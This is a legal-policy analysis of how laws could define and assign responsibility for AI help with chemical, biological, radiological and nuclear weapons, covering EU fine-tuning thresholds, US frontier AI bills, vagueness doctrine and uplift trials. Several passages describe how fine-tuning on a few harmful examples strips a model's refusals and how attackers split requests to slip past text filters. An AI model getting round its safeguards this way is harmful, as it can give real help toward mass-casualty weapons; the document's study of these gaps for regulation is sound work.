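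The safeguards rule is much harder to transfer to a weapons law, because it assumes that a company can recognise the forbidden output. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever asked for it, and software can examine the image before the user sees it. But the same technical explanation may teach a student or seriously help an attacker, and a filter that checks only the text cannot tell the two cases apart. An attacker can also split a project into innocent-looking questions and put them to several services, none of which produces anything that looks like weapons advice.

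Intimate images of adults are an intermediate case, because a picture does not show whether the person consented. Under the recitals, the provider of a system intended for such images must distribute it in a way that makes it possible to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The equivalent for weapons would be a register of verified users, as in the American offence of passing dangerous agents to unregistered people. A register seems more worth copying than the filter, although it would not stop a verified user with bad intentions.

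"Reliably" also means something different for weapons. A filter that stops 99,999 of 100,000 requests for abuse images prevents nearly all of the harm, though the image that gets through is still terrible. If the same filter lets through one request for serious help with a weapon of mass destruction, that failure could matter more than all its successes. But a filter strict enough to block every such request would probably also block a great deal of medicine and chemistry. A weapons law would need to specify how much lawful use may be lost, which the drafters of the image ban hardly had to consider.

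Violations would also be harder to prove. An inspector can show that an image generator is unsafe by typing a request and looking at the result. To show that a chatbot gives real help with a weapon, the inspector needs specialists to judge whether the answer is correct and whether it adds anything to what the user could get without the chatbot. The authority also could not safely publish its evidence.

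### When a fine-tuner becomes responsible

All three rules are written as if one company were the provider, but someone else may have changed the model between its first release and the service the user sees. EU and American drafters have tried several ways of deciding which changes make the modifier responsible. Most rely on how much computation the modifier used, which is easy to measure but an imperfect indicator of danger.

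Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, quoted by PYMNTS, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". (Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to July 2026, probably by mistake, since other law firms were describing them a year earlier.) The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties separate from the Article 5 ban, such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks.

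The guidelines treat a change as significant if the modifier used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model in the AI Act's highest risk class and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The original provider may still have duties as well, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

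California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models that the governor vetoed in 2024, had an absolute cut-off. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that, the bill called the result a "derivative" and left the original developer responsible for it. That developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives would cause or materially enable the gravest harms, including mass-casualty weapons.

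New York's RAISE bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, addressed distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Distillation lets a company reproduce expensive abilities at a small fraction of the price. The bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computation cost more than $5 million. However, the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company could distil a frontier model for $6 million and have no duties under the bill.

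The AI Act has a different rule for systems it calls "high-risk", such as software that sorts job applicants. A company that puts its own brand on one, or substantially changes it, becomes the provider, however little computation it used. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider documentation, warn it about known weaknesses and allow it access for testing. The original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exception in a weapons law would let a developer avoid responsibility by adding one line to its licence.

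| Rule | When the modifier becomes responsible | Who is responsible otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | A significant change, normally shown by more than a third of the original computation | The original provider, for its own model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | The original developer, including for derivatives |
| RAISE bill, June 2025 | Distillation costing more than $5 million, by a developer that has spent over $100 million in total | Nobody, for the distilled model |
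| EU, high-risk systems | Rebranding, a substantial change or a new high-risk purpose | The original provider |

### Why cheap fine-tuning escapes the cut-offs

A rough calculation shows how far B can stay below these figures. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (a number in the model's weights) for each token (a word fragment) of training text. If A trained a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the training took about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a third of which is 4 × 10^25.

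B now fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, or roughly eighty novels. This takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, perhaps a few hundred dollars' worth of rented computing. B would have to use more than 600,000 times as much computing to reach the EU cut-off and 500,000 times as much to reach California's.

Yet B may have changed the model's behaviour completely. Teaching a model to stop refusing takes far less text than teaching it science, because the knowledge is already there. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, undid much of the safety training of one of OpenAI's models. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals by accident, though less severely.

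The one-third test also becomes more lenient as models grow. The more computation A used, the more B can use without becoming a provider, even though the largest models are generally the most dangerous to alter. California's fixed number avoids this problem. Neither threshold covers a series of modifiers who each stay below the cut-off but together move the model further and further from the one A tested.

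The EU's one-third cut-off is only indicative. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the assessment as case by case, and the Commission could reasonably argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute that took. But the same article notes that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the cut-off, so most fine-tuners have probably concluded that they are not providers.

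A weapons law should probably base fine-tuners' duties on the effect of their changes rather than on how much computation they used. It could require anyone who offers a modified version of a highly capable model to others to repeat the original developer's safety tests and keep the results. This would cost B more than the fine-tuning, which is a real objection when thousands of hobbyists modify models. The law could limit the burden by applying the duty only to models that had shown dangerous abilities before their refusals or other safeguards were added.

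### Should the original developer stay responsible?

If the law exempts small modifiers, it needs to make someone else responsible. SB 1047 chose the original developer, for good reasons. A knows its model best and can afford to test it, including by running the cheap fine-tuning itself before release and checking the results. Only A can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that a fine-tuner has to teach the model the subject instead of just removing its refusals. B may be anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay a fine, and penalizing B cannot recover the copies once A has published the weights.

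The main objection is that A has no control over what B does. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that developers cannot predict every use of their models. Her argument is convincing for unusual uses, but not for the removal of refusals, which people have done to many published models. A stronger objection is that A can predict this removal but can't prevent it. If A must guarantee the behaviour of every derivative, its only safe course is not to publish the weights, and researchers and small companies lose a tool because of what a few people might do with it. Holding A responsible for everything would also give B little reason to be careful.

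The EU's image ban contains a possible compromise in the words "without requiring significant technical modification". A provider is responsible for what its system will do as supplied or after minor tampering, but not for what somebody gets out of it by rebuilding it. Responsibility for a fine-tuned model then depends on whether cheap fine-tuning is "significant". If significance is measured by effort, the change is trivial and the provider remains responsible, but if it is measured by effect, fine-tuning may be the biggest change anyone ever makes to the model, and the provider is not responsible. The AI Act does not define the phrase. Paul, Weiss (2026) expected separate Commission guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain during 2026, which might help, but a drafter working on weapons should settle the question in the statute.

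For CBRN weapons, effort is the better measure. If a stranger can unlock serious help with a mass-casualty weapon for a few hundred dollars, it makes little sense to say the model was safe when A released it. A should be responsible for changes that take so little effort, and B for those it makes deliberately or without testing. For models capable of giving such help, this would in effect forbid publishing the weights until someone invents safeguards that survive fine-tuning. People who value open models will find that too restrictive, and they would be right about less capable models.

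### Companies A, B and C under the EU approach

Suppose a legislature adopted the illustrative rules for weapons and kept the EU's definitions.

C would be in the most trouble because it provides a chat service, and it is foreseeable that at least a few members of the public will ask about weapons. If B's version repeatedly answers such questions and C has no filter or monitoring, C is in breach on the day it opens the service, and the authority can act before the user signs up. Leaving its logs unread would not help C, though it might under the American statutes that require knowledge. If C has good filters and this user got past them, C has a reasonable defence, provided it corrects the weakness once it learns of it.

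B could escape the Article 5 ban altogether, because the ban covers only AI systems. Under the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window. If B gives C only modified weights, it has arguably supplied no system. B also spent only a few hundred dollars on computing, so it is unlikely to count as the provider of a new general-purpose model. The rules therefore barely apply to B, even if it deliberately removed the refusals and is the company most to blame. Writing "system or model" in the ban would close most of this gap.

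A can also argue that it published a model, not a system. It could not rely on its open-source licence, because the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover Article 5. If the legislature wrote "system or model", A's position would depend on how easily B unlocked the dangerous answers and whether the court considered the unlocking a significant modification. A would still have separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, whatever B did to its copy.

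The user, acting privately, is not a deployer, so the state would have to rely on its ordinary weapons law.

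## How US frontier AI bills define weapons assistance

A weapons law modelled on the EU's image ban would still have to define "help", which can range from a fact in a school textbook to detailed advice on why someone's attempt failed. American legislators have been drafting definitions since 2024, in bills on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. Most of these definitions determine which dangers a company has to assess and publish plans for, and none is part of a criminal offence, so the drafters could avoid questions that a criminal court would have to answer.

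### The wording from 2024 to 2026

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, the bill used a direct test of uplift. It covered models with a "hazardous capability", meaning that somebody could use the model to cause certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. The first harm listed was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon resulting in mass casualties.

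By June, the bill no longer included the comparison. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators, the amended bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it could "cause or enable" a "critical harm". The committee called this the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect, because it applied only in extreme cases, but also wanted more work on the bill's terminology. The final text, passed in August, covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

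Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something dangerous, such as "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

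Under SB 53, the model gives the assistance, and the company contributes to the harm by building or releasing the model. These two steps solve a problem with the "red lines" proposals, which forbid AI systems to do things even though no court can punish an AI system. SB 53's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, so company A's publication of its weights would count as deployment.

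Legislators changed the wording of SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They merged a separate definition of dangerous capabilities into "catastrophic risk" and added an exclusion for public information.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used SB 1047's phrase "caused or materially enabled" and set a minimum harm of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An earlier State Senate print of the bill made developers responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if they had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. The legislature replaced this test with three conditions from accident law: the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the other person's action had to be reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security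 had to be a reasonable way of preventing or reducing the harm.

That definition never took effect either. The governor had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). She signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the sponsor, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (PolicyRisk, *New York S 8828*). The amended act copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White.

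Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a similar definition in Congress in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps most of the California text but replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list.

The July bill has not passed, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its original cosponsors, published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) noted that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version as of early December.

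A month before the FRONTIER Act, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered a much shorter definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment, which appears not to have become law, would have relaxed competition law so that companies could share information about AI security risks, or agree to delay a release after notifying the government. Those risks include AI's potential to "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon.

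A broad definition does little harm in Latta's amendment because it only widens what companies are allowed to do, but the same words in a prohibition would expose companies to punishment for more kinds of conduct. The amendment also defines "assistance", but that definition would not suit a weapons offence because it covers what companies give one another, such as software, data and staff.

| Text and status | Verb of causation | Quality of help | Comparison with public information | Size of harm |
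|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first draft (February 2024; replaced) | "enable" | None | "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | Mass casualties |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed, September 2024) | "caused or materially enabled" | None | Excludes what an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere | Mass casualties |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text (replaced before taking effect) | "caused or materially enabled" | None | None | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion |
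| SB 53 (in force) and RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | "materially contribute" | "expert-level" | Excludes what is public in a "substantially similar form" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not passed) | "materially contribute" | None | "not publicly available", plus SB 53's exclusion | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
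| Latta amendment, June 2026 (apparently not enacted) | "substantially facilitate" | None | None | None |

### The quality of an answer and the difference it makes

"Expert-level" describes the answer, while "materially enabled" describes what the answer allowed someone to do. If a chatbot gives a specialist an expert-level answer she already knew, it adds nothing to what she can do. If it notices that a beginner has been stuck for weeks because he misread a label, its help is arguably not expert-level, since any careful student could have spotted the mistake, but without it he might have given up.

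SB 53 deals sensibly with help to specialists, because the company must also contribute materially to the harm, but it deals badly with help to beginners, who are a large part of the worry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes a report that Governor Newsom commissioned, which found growing evidence that models add to CBRN risks "for novices". The drafters may have meant help that brings a novice closer to an expert's ability. If so, they should have written that, since it is a different test from the one in the bill.

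It is also unclear which expert they had in mind. A chemistry graduate, a leading professor and a veteran of a state weapons programme could all be called experts, but they know very different things. If a graduate counts, the phrase excludes less every year, because as models improve, nearly every competent answer to a scientific question reaches that level. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 includes a statement that it may become outdated and requires a state agency to recommend changes. But the agency's review, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not the meaning of "catastrophic risk".

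"Materially enabled" fits the beginner better, but "materially" sets no threshold. Suppose a model's help raises a man's chance of completing a weapon from 1% to 3%, so that he will still almost certainly fail. A prosecutor would stress that his chance tripled, while the company's lawyer would stress that it rose by two percentage points. "Substantially easier or more likely", from the early New York print, has the same ambiguity and adds another, because help that saves a competent attacker three months may make the work much easier without making success more likely.

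"Contribute" is a weaker verb than "enable", because help can contribute to an outcome that would have happened without it. SB 53's causation test is therefore easier to meet than the 2025 New York text's, but its test for the quality of the help is harder to meet. Latta's "facilitate" is probably weaker than "enable" too, since it can mean just making something easier, though "substantially" at least excludes trivial help.

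### Information that is already public

The exclusions in SB 1047 and SB 53 keep developers from being held responsible for repeating what is in any library, which would seem unfair. They also supply the baseline that the majority in *Arthur* never considered. But much of a model's value to an attacker may come from what it does with public facts.

Suppose a model collects facts from forty published papers, correctly resolves a conflict between two of them and arranges everything in a usable order. The finished answer was not public, even though every fact in it was. Under SB 1047's final wording, the model's developer could argue that "information" meant the individual facts, each of which an ordinary person could have looked up. A court that agreed would exempt the kind of help that saves an attacker the most work.

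SB 53's phrase "in a substantially similar form" makes it harder to argue that a corrected set of instructions was already public because its facts were scattered across forty papers. But the law does not explain how to judge similarity. If a review article contains nine-tenths of a model's answer, the two texts are similar by length, yet the missing tenth may be what everyone who tried to follow the article had been unable to work out. A weapons statute should probably treat selecting, correcting and adapting public facts as assistance in its own right. It could do so without restricting the facts themselves.

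The exclusion also sensibly requires that the information be available from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model, so a company cannot excuse its chatbot by pointing to a rival's. The 2025 New York text left that excuse open, because a user who could have asked a rival's chatbot arguably gained very little from the company's. The exclusion still has a loophole, because if somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a public forum, which is not a foundation model, the next company whose chatbot gives the same answer could call the information public. A drafter could specify that information originally from a model does not count as public, but investigators would struggle to prove where an anonymous post came from.

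The FRONTIER Act's July text keeps SB 53's exclusion but also requires that the *assistance* be "not publicly available". Read literally, the definition would not cover the chatbots that most people use, because anyone can use them and their assistance is therefore publicly available. Obernolte and his colleagues cannot have wanted this, and a court would look for a way to avoid it. But the phrase "from a source other than a foundation model" appears in the exclusion and not in the assistance requirement, and judges often assume that legislators leave words out on purpose. Repeating the phrase in the requirement would fix the problem.

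### The number of victims

Every text except Latta's sets a minimum level of harm. SB 1047 required "mass casualties" from a weapon but gave no figure. The later bills added figures, which make the rule clearer but more arbitrary near the cutoff. For example, SB 53's threshold for serious injuries is met at fifty-one people but not at fifty. The property figure excludes falls in share prices.

A high minimum suits a law about planning for disasters, but in a criminal law it would leave out some serious attacks. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people and made seventeen others ill. That total is well below the minimum of 50, so the attack would qualify only through property damage. The sender posted the letters in two batches about three weeks apart, so a defence lawyer could argue that they were two incidents, each with its own total. An attack that fails,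 or that the police stop in time, has no victims to count towards the minimum.

SB 53 covers the risk of harm, so the harm need not have happened. An attack that hurt nobody might still be evidence that a model had created a risk of mass death. But a prosecutor dealing with a failed plot would have to prove how many people it would otherwise have hurt, perhaps from only some notes and a few materials.

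The FRONTIER Act relaxes the requirement only for incident reporting. Companies would have to report some incidents even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes this but criticizes the bill for still letting the government act only on large events.

*Bond* is a good reason to keep some minimum, but a criminal statute could base it on the harm a weapon could cause instead of the harm that occurred, by covering help with a weapon *capable* of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The offence would then include help with a plot that the police stopped before the attack.

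### Cyberattacks

An international ban would also cover help with major cyberattacks, but SB 53 mostly does not. It covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a person directs the attack and the model writes the software, the cyberattack provision does not require the company to plan for that risk, however large the damage. The amended RAISE Act has the same gap.

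SB 1047's final text was wider, also covering a model "providing precise instructions" for attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. "Precise" is a test of quality, like "expert-level", but it is easier to apply because a jury can see whether an answer spells out what to do, without deciding how much an expert knows.

The FRONTIER Act and the Latta amendment list cyber weapons alongside chemical and biological weapons, but neither defines cyber weapons. A law that copied the phrase would have the same problem as Britain's hacking-tools offence, because "cyber weapon" could describe many of the programs that security researchers share. Adding the word "offensive", as the Latta amendment does, would not exclude those programs.

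### Three answers from one chatbot

Suppose company C's chatbot runs on a model large enough for all of these laws to apply, and it gives one of three answers to a user who later injures 200 people with a CBRN weapon. That is enough victims to satisfy every definition.

The textbook answer is a basic scientific fact taught in any introductory course. The synthesis is the content of forty public papers, corrected and rearranged. In the troubleshooting answer, the user has described a failed attempt, and the chatbot identifies the mistake and explains how to fix it. Nobody has published that advice, because it concerns one person's work.

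| | Textbook fact | Synthesis | Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | No | Disputed: each fact was accessible, but the whole was not | Yes, if it made a material difference |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Probably not, though nothing excludes public facts | Yes, if it made a material difference | Yes, if it made a material difference |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | No | Probably | Only if the advice was "expert-level" |
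| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | No | Probably, unless help from a public chatbot is "publicly available" | The same |
| Latta amendment | Probably not | Probably | Probably |

Even in the easy case of a textbook fact, the grounds for exclusion differ. Most of the bills exclude the fact because it is public. Under the 2025 New York text, the company would have to argue that the fact made no material difference. That is not always true, because a beginner may not know which book to open, and a chatbot that picks out the right fact at the right moment helps with that. The exclusions in the other bills apply regardless of that help.

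The bills differ most on the synthesis. A biologist could have assembled it in a few weeks, but a beginner perhaps never could, so under "materially enabled" the same answer might count for one user and not for the other. This is a problem for C, which usually cannot tell the two users apart. The February 2024 draft of SB 1047 had a similar problem because it did not specify for whom the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without the model.

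Troubleshooting is probably the most dangerous of the three, because it helps people who would otherwise have given up. Oddly, SB 53, the only one of these laws now in force, could exclude such advice because the mistake was simple.

### Could a prosecutor use these definitions?

American courts strike down a criminal law as too vague under the constitutional guarantee of due process if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide case by case whom to punish. Other legal systems have similar requirements. Germany's constitution, for example, allows punishment only if a law defined the offence before the act.

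Courts tolerate vaguer wording in business regulation than in criminal law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can study the rules and ask officials what they mean, and that unclear wording does less damage when the penalty is civil. SB 53 also regulates businesses and carries civil penalties, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. A company unsure whether a risk is "material" can discuss the doubt in its published plan. A criminal law would need clearer wording, because people who could go to prison need to know beforehand what it prohibits.

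A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, repeats SB 53's definition almost exactly but would also forbid a large developer to use or deploy a model that poses "unreasonable catastrophic risk". To apply the ban, a company would have to judge whether a risk was foreseeable, material and unreasonable, whether the model's contribution would be material, whether the help was expert-level, and whether something substantially similar was already public. Judges routinely make individual judgements like these in accident cases, but a criminal law that required all of them together would give a defendant very little warning of what was illegal.

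"Expert-level" has the best chance of surviving a vagueness challenge. A federal law already makes it a crime to give a foreign terrorist organisation "expert advice or assistance", which it defines as help derived from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), people who wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to use international law peacefully argued that this was too vague. All nine justices rejected that argument because the planned teaching plainly fell within the law's wording. The Court also relied on the requirement that defendants know they are helping such an organisation. An AI statute with a similar definition and a knowledge requirement would be in a fairly strong position. SB 53 does not define "expert-level" and, because it creates no crime, did not need a mental element.

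The risk wording would be harder to defend. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was, and their answers were inconsistent. The Court did not object to phrases like "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what a defendant actually did. Prosecuting a developer for releasing a model that no one had yet misused would be closer to what the Court rejected, because the jury would have to imagine the attack, the attacker and the model's part in it.

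Even after an attack, when a jury has real events to consider, "materially contribute" is hard to apply. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a heroin dealer over the death of a customer who had taken several drugs. They argued that it was enough that the heroin contributed to the death. The Supreme Court held that the statute required proof that the customer would have lived without the heroin. Justice Scalia asked whether a drug that made death 50%, 15% or 5% more likely would satisfy the looser test, and answered, "Who knows." He wrote that such uncertainty does not fit the criminal standard of proof. Congress can still choose the word "contribute", but juries would have no guidance on how much contribution is enough.

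Requiring the prosecutor to prove that the person would have failed without the model's help would often make conviction impossible. In the earlier example, the help raises a man's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Out of a hundred people like him, three succeed with the help, and one of those would have succeeded without it. If he is one of the three, the probability that he needed the help is two in three. That would be enough in a civil case, but it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. For the probability to reach 95%, the model would have to multiply his chance of success by 20.

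A criminal offence should therefore probably describe the act of helping rather than its measured effect. The terrorism law also usefully defines "training" as instruction designed to impart "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". A weapons offence could cover specific instructions for making a weapon capable of causing mass casualties, or advice on a particular person's attempt to make one. It would also need a mental element. The offence would cover the troubleshooting even if the mistake was elementary or the attack failed, but it would not cover the textbook fact.

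It would still be uncertain whether the synthesis counts as weapons assistance, because a chatbot can arrange a summary of forty papers as a review article or as a set of instructions. A legislature could leave the doubtful cases to a regulator. This uncertainty matters less when the worst penalty the company faces is a fine.

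## Capability and compute thresholds: can measured uplift carry legal weight?

A jury would struggle to decide how much a chatbot's answer helped a particular attacker. A legislature could avoid that question by having researchers measure a model's uplift on volunteers before release, and attaching legal duties or even criminal liability to the result. In a human uplift trial, one group works with the model and a comparison group works without it, and the difference between their results is the measured uplift. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), people deciding how to release and govern models increasingly cite such trials.

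### Amazon's definition of material uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a numerical test. Most of its authors did the work at Amazon. The paper defines material uplift as how much a model increases an attacker's capability beyond what they could achieve with public tools such as internet search, published research and online forums.

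To measure uplift, volunteers write attack plans, and specialists grade the plans without knowing who had the model. Uplift is material if any one of the graded measures, such as the accuracy of a stage or its estimated chance of success, passes two tests. The gap between the groups must be statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gap that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the model made no difference. It must also be at least a tenth of the measure's scale. Without this size test, a trivial improvement could count as material in a very large trial. The gain must appear both when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to revise a plan they already have.

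The plans must cover most of a weapons effort: acquiring materials, equipment and people; producing the weapon; preparing it for use; delivering it; and avoiding injury and arrest. The exact stages vary with the type of weapon. Even excellent help with one stage may be useless to someone who cannot get past the next, so it makes sense to cover the whole effort. But under the two tests, a gain at one stage alone makes the uplift material.

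Each scenario must also involve a plan to cause at least 100 casualties, except the nuclear scenario, where the goal is to steal and smuggle material. Because the threshold applies to the plan, nobody has to count victims or estimate how many people a foiled plot would have hurt.

The reliability criterion is the hardest part to defend as law. Specialists estimate the chance that each model-assisted plan would lead to delivery of the weapon and to mass casualties, and Gupta and colleagues compare the average estimates with how often real plots reached each of those outcomes. In their historical data, 214 of 387 chemical plots ended in the use of a chemical, so the delivery threshold is 55%. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots reached delivery, so that threshold is 7%. A plan with a 23% chance of delivery would therefore exceed the threshold if it were radiological but not if it were chemical.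 One more successful radiological plot in the records would have raised the radiological threshold to nearly 10%.

An overall finding of uplift also requires that specialists rate at least 10% of the model's sampled conversations as expert-level, and that practical technical instruction appear in more than 70% of the cases where people used the model.

### What the Amazon study found

Gupta and colleagues tried this on a pre-release frontier model with 527 volunteers. Most had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. For each type of weapon, the researchers divided them into three groups of 35 to 49. One group planned with only a search engine, another had the model from the start, and the third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised with the model on the second. Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans, and each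 plan received four to six evaluations.

| Weapon type | Material uplift? | Rated expert-level | Delivery: estimate (threshold) | Mass casualties: estimate (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not measured |

The expert-level column is relevant to California's SB 53, which covers models that provide "expert-level assistance". This model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields but material uplift in only one. Gupta and colleagues concluded that expert-level teaching no longer distinguishes dangerous models from others. If that is right, nearly every frontier model fits SB 53's phrase, and the rest of the definition has to narrow what the law covers.

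After the study, the team retrained the model and updated its content filters, and in a repeat of the test it no longer exceeded the thresholds. That was a good use of the trial, but it is less clear that the original finding would have convinced a court. The written results report a significant radiological gain for plans made from scratch, while the rule also requires one for revised plans. The specialists could also only predict whether the plans would work, since nobody could ethically carry them out.

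Most company policies give a court a less precise standard than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. "Material" has the same problem, and the Amazon team had to choose the 5% and ten-point figures itself. The vagueness matters more under SB 53 because the state can fine a company for violating its own framework, and a violation is very hard to prove if the framework commits the company to nothing measurable.

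### Trials with novices

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The trial had 153 novices, while earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of a process for producing a virus, some with mid-2025 language models and some without. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, although those with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

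The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial with 57 novices and eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks. Ten of the novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and answered the written questions. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. People with access to models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet.

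A statute needs to use a ratio like that with care, because it could mean a rise in correct answers from 1% to about 4% or from 20% to 83%. A law that banned any doubling would cover both, but a law with a threshold of ten percentage points would cover only the second. The ratio also measures correct answers, and a person who can answer questions about virology may still fail at laboratory work.

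The models in both trials were about a year and a half old by December 2026, which is several generations in this industry. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models were more accurate. Many people had explained the poor result by saying that laboratory skill comes from practice and cannot be put into words. That may still be part of it, but the novices were also following bad instructions. A legislature that used the 2025 result to set a threshold would be relying on mistakes that current models make less often.

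The measured uplift also depends on who the volunteers are. The biosecurity review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. The Amazon study excluded anyone with a completed degree in the field because they may already be capable without a model. A trial that tests only beginners could therefore clear a model that is most useful to a graduate student.

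In a November 2026 trial, the developer of a model called Beam instead tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was small and had a major outlier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the result would look the same if both models helped equally.

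### An invented trial

Suppose 100 people attempt a harmless task that stands in for part of a weapons effort, and half of them use the model. If 20% succeed without it and 36% succeed with it, the gain is 16 percentage points, which sounds large.

The usual estimate of the uncertainty in this 16-point gain is the square root of [(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) + (0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 50)], or about 0.088. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 17 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +33 points. A range calculated this way would contain the true gain in about 95 of 100 such trials. These results are consistent with the model adding nothing and with it more than doubling the success rate.

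| People in each group | Success without the model | Success with it | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 36% | 16 points | −1 to +33 |
| 200 | 20% | 36% | 16 points | +7 to +25 |
| 200, after public tools improve | 32% | 36% | 4 points | −5 to +13 |

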